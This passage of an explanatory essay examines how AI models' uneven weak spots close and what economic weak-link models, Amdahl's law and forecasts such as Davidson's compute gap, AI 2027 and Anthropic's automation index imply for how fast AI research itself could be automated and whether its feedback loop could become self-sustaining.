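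Much research is competent engineering that doesn't need an exceptional researcher, and AI can sometimes make up for weaker ideas by trying many of them. That only works if someone can recognise the good results, and judging results is still one of models' weaknesses.

### What would tell the models apart

Each way of closing weak spots predicts a different pattern in a fixed list of tasks that researchers follow over several generations of models.

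| If weak spots close | Researchers should see |
|---|---|
| Independently | Closures come further apart as fewer spots remain, and models with similar overall scores have different weak spots |
| Because companies move effort | Spots close soon after companies start working on them, faster as fewer remain, while neglected ones stay open |
| With one general capability | Spots that nobody worked on close too, in a similar order at every company and at similar overall scores |

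The MIT data look most like the result of one general capability improving, because newer models gained by similar amounts at every task length and in most job families. But these are averages over thousands of tasks, and averages can rise smoothly even if individual tasks cross their thresholds independently. A better test would check whether a model's overall score predicts which tasks it fails.

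Claude Opus 4.6 was poor at reading clocks despite its long time horizon on METR's software tasks, which is evidence against the view that a single capability determines performance on all tasks. The quick gains on the ARC-AGI puzzles better fit the view that companies shift effort between tasks, because the tests were public and companies had a reason to work on them. But rising general capability could have produced the same gains, and companies rarely say how much effort they put into a particular benchmark.

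None of these tests covers the weak spots that matter most for AI research, such as choosing questions and abandoning dead ends. The closest measurement is Anthropic's comparison of how well models and its own researchers choose the next step in a research session. If Anthropic ran a similar comparison on choosing research problems for each new model, the results would show whether that skill improves along with the others, improves only after the company trains for it, or barely improves.

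## What do forecasters and economists conclude?

Forecasts of how long the last research tasks will take to automate depend on how AI's weak spots close, though few forecasters frame it that way. Those who expect a slow finish usually assume that each weak spot has its own cause, or that the hardest tasks need far more capability than the rest. A fast finish usually assumes that general improvement or concentrated effort will fix the remaining weak spots. Most of these forecasts are recent, so events have tested only a few of them.

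### Weak spots with separate causes

Helen Toner, in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, a talk from October 2025, argues that AI may keep getting better while remaining bad at important things. Toner works at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre. One of her examples is a small shop that Anthropic let Claude run in its office. Claude set prices and sold things, but when someone offered $100 for drinks that cost $15, it said it would consider the offer. She gives four reasons to expect this unevenness to last:

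- Some work is hard to verify. The results of a business strategy take years to appear, and even planning a child's summer camps has no obvious reward signal.
- Some context is hard to put into a prompt. Anyone can paste in a codebase, but a colleague of hers who manages grants relies on clumsy web portals, out-of-date guidance and knowing whom to ask.
- In some settings, hackers or enemies are trying to make the system fail, and determined people can still trick models.
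- Some work is physical. Toner's husband, a chemist, builds parts for his experiments, finds that they don't quite work and builds them again.

Only the first two clearly apply to AI research. It is hard to verify whether a research question was well chosen, and some of what researchers know about a project never gets written down. The others apply less clearly. Toner uses a scientific team as an example of a setting where nobody is trying to mislead the AI, and AI researchers do most of their work on computers.

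Her four reasons fit the independent-closing model best, because a better way to verify business advice wouldn't help a robot build lab equipment. But if most of the weak spots in AI research come from only one or two of these causes, they might close in a few large groups.

Toner thinks some people may be right that once AI can do AI research, it will fix everything else it does badly. But this argument can't be used to estimate how long AI research itself will take to automate, because it assumes that AI has already overcome its weaknesses at research.

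Toner says AI could stay jagged and still eventually beat people at most or all things, with a lot of disruption before then. She doesn't forecast slow progress. Her main prediction held up over the following year, in which models mastered ARC-AGI-2 but still did badly on questions about ordinary photographs. She didn't say when any particular weakness would disappear, so the year's results can't show whether weaknesses will last long enough to make the final research tasks slow to automate.

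### What weak links do to output

Economists have a mathematical version of the argument for a slow finish. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, treat production as a set of tasks that are all essential. If *Y_i* is the output of task *i*, total output is

Y = (Y_1^((σ−1)/σ) + … + Y_n^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)), with σ < 1

As in Kwa's calculation for Anthropic's researchers, σ measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When it is below 1, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative, so a task with infinite output drops out of the sum and the remaining tasks limit total output. With two tasks and σ = 0.5, the formula becomes Y = 1/(1/Y_1 + 1/Y_2). If both tasks produce 2 units, total output is 1. Raising the first task's output tenfold brings the total to 1.8, and making it infinite brings the total only to 2.

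Now suppose machines become infinitely good at tasks that account for a share *s* of the economy, and nothing else changes. Output grows by a factor of

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

| Tasks that machines do infinitely well | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2% of the economy | +0.9% | +2% | +6% |
| Half of all labour, a third of the economy | +19% | +50% | +238% |

Jones and Tonetti use σ = 0.3 and describe the bottom-left result as 18%. Amdahl's law corresponds to σ = 0.5. The result is very sensitive to σ, and at σ = 1 the gain would be infinite.

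These gains are for a fixed list of automated tasks. When Jones and Tonetti let the list grow, automation produces more ideas, which lead to more automation. In one simulation, machines keep improving relative to people as they have in US private business since 1950, and economic growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. In the other, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, and growth approaches 10% a year by 2040. Income in that simulation becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

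In the first of these futures, growth eventually explodes if machines take over every task and falls to a low rate if the last 3% is never automated, but the two paths look almost the same for 75 years, until late this century. So ordinary growth figures probably can't show whether the last tasks will ever be automated.

Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines in private business improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. They call their numbers preliminary. The estimate depends on how quickly machines took over tasks in the past, which they measured by asking ChatGPT, a method they describe as a "heroic measurement". If the true rate of automation was half of ChatGPT's figure, the minimum falls to 0.1 percentage points a year.

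In their model, a single stock of ideas makes machines better at every task, and a fixed curve determines which tasks machines take over first. This is a version of the general-capability model with very widely spread thresholds. The slow finish comes from that spread, from the low σ and from people improving slowly at the tasks they still do.

The economist Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that companies would aim their research at the bottleneck tasks, whereas ideas in this model improve all tasks at once. His alternative is essentially the model in which companies move effort. He adds that the model he criticizes can't represent AI improving itself, because it treats ideas about AI like any other ideas. But he admits that suggesting extensions is much easier than building them.

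Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. The author heard Charles Jones present the work and expects faster growth because he thinks automation will come earlier than Jones is willing to consider.

Neither side's growth forecast provides much direct evidence about AI research. Jones and Tonetti's examples of tasks that may need people for decades include running a kindergarten classroom and rewiring a renovated building, and AI companies can improve their models without automating either. Charles Jones gives an example more relevant to research in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). Computers invert matrices extremely quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

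### Weak links in research

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, applies weak links to research with a fixed budget. Suppose a share *s* of the budget already goes on machines and other equipment. AI takes over some of the tasks people do, leaving them a share ρ, and all the machines become infinitely productive. With the same degree of complementarity as Amdahl's law, research speeds up by at most

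1 / (ρ × (1 − s))²

Jones's limit includes a square because the whole budget can go to the remaining human tasks if machines no longer cost anything. Amdahl's law leaves out this shift in spending, so its limit is the square root of Jones's. The table takes *s* to be a third, as Jones does.

| Share of current human tasks that AI takes over | Limit if no money moves | Jones's limit |
|---|---|---|
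| none | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| 25% | 2 | 4 |
| 50% | 3 | 9 |
| 90% | 15 | 225 |
| 99% | 150 | 22,500 |

In Jones's model, AI that is infinitely good at a quarter of the human tasks can at most quadruple the pace of research. For a tenfold speedup, AI must take over about half of the tasks, however good it is. If it does 80% of the tasks, it needs to be only about ten times more productive than today's machines to reach the same speedup. Jones therefore thinks the share of tasks matters more than extreme skill at a few of them.

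The higher limit assumes that research labs can spend the freed money on more of the scarce work. That may be hard when the scarce work is judging which questions matter, since a lab can't easily hire ten times as many people who are good at it. The true limit could then be closer to the middle column. The formula also assumes that every machine becomes infinitely productive. Suppose AI improves only half of the equipment side of research, and the rest is laboratories, microscopes or, in AI research, computing power for experiments. The speedup with no new tasks automated is then at most 1.44 instead of 2.25.

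Jones takes his value for complementarity from his earlier study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which estimated it for hundreds of scientific and technical fields by comparing research teams. The study looked at differences in people, not machines, so it is indirect evidence about AI. Jones also argues from history that a computer can invert in a minute a matrix that would take him a lifetime by hand, but progress in economics hasn't sped up nearly as much.

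Jones takes the automated share as given, so these limits don't depend on how AI's weak spots improve. They show how much faster research could go when the share is 50% or 90%, but not how long it takes to get from 50% to 90%.

### How much work has to stay human?

All of these limits depend on the share of work that people must keep doing, which nobody seems to have measured. Studies of working time seem the obvious source for an estimate. In a 2016 study in Annals of Internal Medicine, researchers followed 57 American physicians for 430 hours and found that the physicians spent 27% of the day face to face with patients and 49% on records and desk work. If only the time with patients still required a person, Amdahl's law would limit the speedup to 3.7 times.

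But the study didn't measure how much of the physicians' work their patients needed. Physicians might be able to shorten some appointments without harming anyone, which would raise the limit. Some of the desk work may depend on a physician's judgement, which would lower the limit. If the necessary share were 10%, the limit would be 10, and if it were 40%, the limit would be 2.5.

AI research has the same problem. When Kwa assumed that coding took up half of a researcher's time, he was describing how researchers used to work. Part of the other half may have been meetings that a smaller team wouldn't need. This affects Cotra's calculation less because it works backwards from how much research has sped up, but it relies on METR's uncertain estimate.

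A better measurement would start with a finished result, such as a successful experiment, and find the team that achieved it with the least human time. Economists have compared organisations with the best performers in this way since the 1970s. The best team's time would show how little human work is enough today, but the lowest possible amount could be smaller.

Benjamin Jones suggests using AI benchmarks instead. In PaperBench, a model tries to replicate 20 machine-learning papers, which the benchmark's creators divided into 8,316 separately graded tasks. At the time of his paper, the best model could complete 21% of these tasks. PaperBench covers part of the research process in detail, but it doesn't test choosing a research question, because the questions come from the papers.

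### Long waits and sudden gains

In his December 2025 essay in One Useful Thing, Mollick predicts that AI progress on whole jobs will come in "lurches". It will stall on one reverse salient, the weakness that holds everything else back, and then jump when a company fixes that weakness.

Amdahl's law explains why the jump can be so large. Suppose AI does 90% of a project 100 times faster than people, and the rest consists of two tasks that AI can't speed up, each taking 5% of the original time. The project then runs about 9 times faster. If AI becomes 100 times faster than people at one of these tasks, the project runs about 17 times faster. If it also does so at the other, the project runs 100 times faster. The two improvements to the AI are the same size, but the first less than doubles the project's speed and the second multiplies it by almost six. Someone watching only the overall speed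 would see a long period of modest gains and then a sudden large one.

Benchmarks also may not show how close the jump is. If a model improves on a weak spot but stays below the automation threshold, people still have to do the task, so the project barely speeds up. Mollick advises watching the bottlenecks instead of the benchmarks and warns that there will be little notice before a bottleneck disappears.

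Some delays don't depend on AI's abilities. In Mollick's example, even if AI finds promising drugs ten times faster, clinical trials still need time to recruit and monitor patients, and regulators still have to review the results. AI companies need fewer outside approvals than drug companies, but training runs also take time.

Mollick's argument fits the model in which companies move effort to whatever is holding them back, with the added assumption that each obstacle is large and is overcome suddenly. It doesn't predict how long each obstacle will last. In 2025 he named memory, learning on the job and acting in the physical world as possible next obstacles. OpenAI's adapter for ARC-AGI-3 has since helped with one kind of memory, but it doesn't let a model learn permanently from its work.

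Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe the opposite pattern, a burst of progress that then stalls. Suppose training a model requires two processes, and their computing costs add up. If *A₁* and *A₂* are the efficiencies of the two processes, overall efficiency *A* follows

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

This is the weak-link formula again, with σ = 0.5. If both efficiencies start at 1 and AI improves only the second, overall efficiency rises quickly at first, from 0.5 to 0.91 when *A₂* reaches 10, but it can't exceed 1 however good the second process becomes. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, which ends unless AI starts helping with the first process too. They expect the biggest gains where results are easy to check, such as making a trained model run faster, and smaller gains in designing new kinds of model.

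Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare AI agents to robots in an orchard. Many observers think agents already contribute to frontier research but pick only the low-hanging fruit. If so, the recent acceleration could be a spurt that slows once the easy improvements run out.

### From a compute gap to the end of 2027

Davidson's 2023 report is the best-known early model in which the last tasks are automated quickly. He estimated that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of them, and called this difference the "effective FLOP gap" (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer). His model is a version of the general-capability model because it assumes that every task becomes possible at some level of effective compute.

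At recent growth rates, crossing Davidson's 10,000-fold gap in effective compute would take about three and a half years, compared with the eight he estimated without AI's help. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010 and that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year. Together, these multiply effective compute by 12 to 15 a year. But Davidson's plausible range for the gap, from ten times to 100 million times, still gives anything from under a year to about seven years. There is also little public data on training compute since 2024, and its growth may slow. Davidson's later work with other economists describes networks of feedback loops instead of relying on one gap.

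*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, is more specific about research. It has separate milestones for coding and research judgement, with AI becoming better than the best human programmers in March 2027 and better than the best researchers some months later. METR found that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled, which the commentator Zvi takes to mean that events are several months ahead of the scenario. But the finding concerns the period before the coding milestone, so it doesn't show whether research judgement will follow coding within months, which is the scenario's most important assumption about the last research tasks.

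Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, extrapolates from Anthropic's automation index. Zvi quotes him as concluding that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that near-full automation is plausible by the end of that year. The index has only two published readings, under 1% in February 2026 and 26% in August. We can fit each of the closing models to these readings if we take the first as 1%.

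| How tasks reach the "leads" level | Share in February 2027 | Claude leads 99% of the work |
|---|---|---|
| Independently, at a constant rate for each task | 45% | early 2034 |
| Because companies move effort, with full returns | 51% | early 2028 |
| With one general capability, thresholds on a bell curve | 85% | July 2027 |

The same two numbers give finishing dates more than six years apart. Todd's forecast falls between the last two rows, so it relies on the remaining tasks being not much harder to reach than the first quarter. A reading in February 2027 would help rule out some of these assumptions if Anthropic still rates the work the same way.

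Even the last row isn't full automation, because a person still supervises work that Claude leads. The index has recorded no work at the highest level, so there is no trend to extrapolate for that level.

According to Zvi, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR's estimate of a twofold speedup suggests this was too low, although METR's uncertainty range doesn't quite rule out 1.3.

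Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicted in 2026 that the effective workforces of leading AI companies would grow from thousands to tens of thousands, and then to hundreds of thousands, within a year or two. By August, Anthropic had around 30,000 agents working at any one time, which fits the first step. That count doesn't measure how much useful work the agents do, and agents that share a weakness may still have to wait for the same few people.

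### Can the feedback loop sustain itself?

A fast finish is more likely if better AI speeds up AI research enough to keep progress accelerating. Cunningham and colleagues call this a self-sustaining acceleration, which means that progress speeds up even if the number of researchers and the supply of computing power stop growing. It happens when the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of algorithms on capability > 1

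The first number is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that both roughly triple each year, which gives 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, and earlier research implies that the third number is then about 6.5. The second number therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point on the index must make research about 15% more productive.

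Their rough estimate from engineers' reports is about 9% since coding agents appeared. Multiplying 0.09 by 6.5 gives about 0.6, which is too low for a self-sustaining acceleration. The loop would still amplify a one-off increase in research effort. The initial improvement in algorithms would lead to a second about 0.6 times as large, then a third about 0.6 times as large as the second, and so on, adding up to about 2.4 times the original gain before the effect faded.

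The conclusion depends heavily on how fast algorithms are improving. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates, which we can put into the same formula while keeping everything else fixed:

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | What the estimate covers | Gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | pretraining at frontier scale | 18% |
| 3 times | pretraining | 15% |
| 3.5 times | the whole development process | 13% |
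| 10 times | the whole development process | 7% |

At the highest estimate, the current 9% would already be enough. The estimates measure different things, since pretraining is only the first and usually largest stage of training, but even the two that cover the whole process give opposite answers. Cunningham and colleagues say the 9% has been rising, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration soon.

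Two of the nine economists, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, call the calibration "very loose" in a note published by METR (2026). They list several reasons why an acceleration might fade, including shortages of data and computing power, but do not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. AI companies could narrow the uncertainty by publishing, for example, how much they spend on running AI systems for their own research, which is not public now.

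Full automation and self-sustaining acceleration don't have to arrive together. Cunningham and colleagues show that machines able to design better machines wouldn't necessarily cause an intelligence explosion, although the statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that they "unquestionably" would. New ideas may become harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them, so progress could slow down even if AI did every research task. Progress could also accelerate while people still did some of the tasks, as long as those tasks didn't become the bottleneck.

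The feedback loop needs only the abilities that improve algorithms, so an AI system could also speed up its own development without getting much better at most other tasks, such as giving legal advice or reading clocks. Cunningham and colleagues expect that such progress would probably favour tasks that are easy to verify, including much of coding and mathematics, and that its effects on the economy would be "exceptionally jagged".
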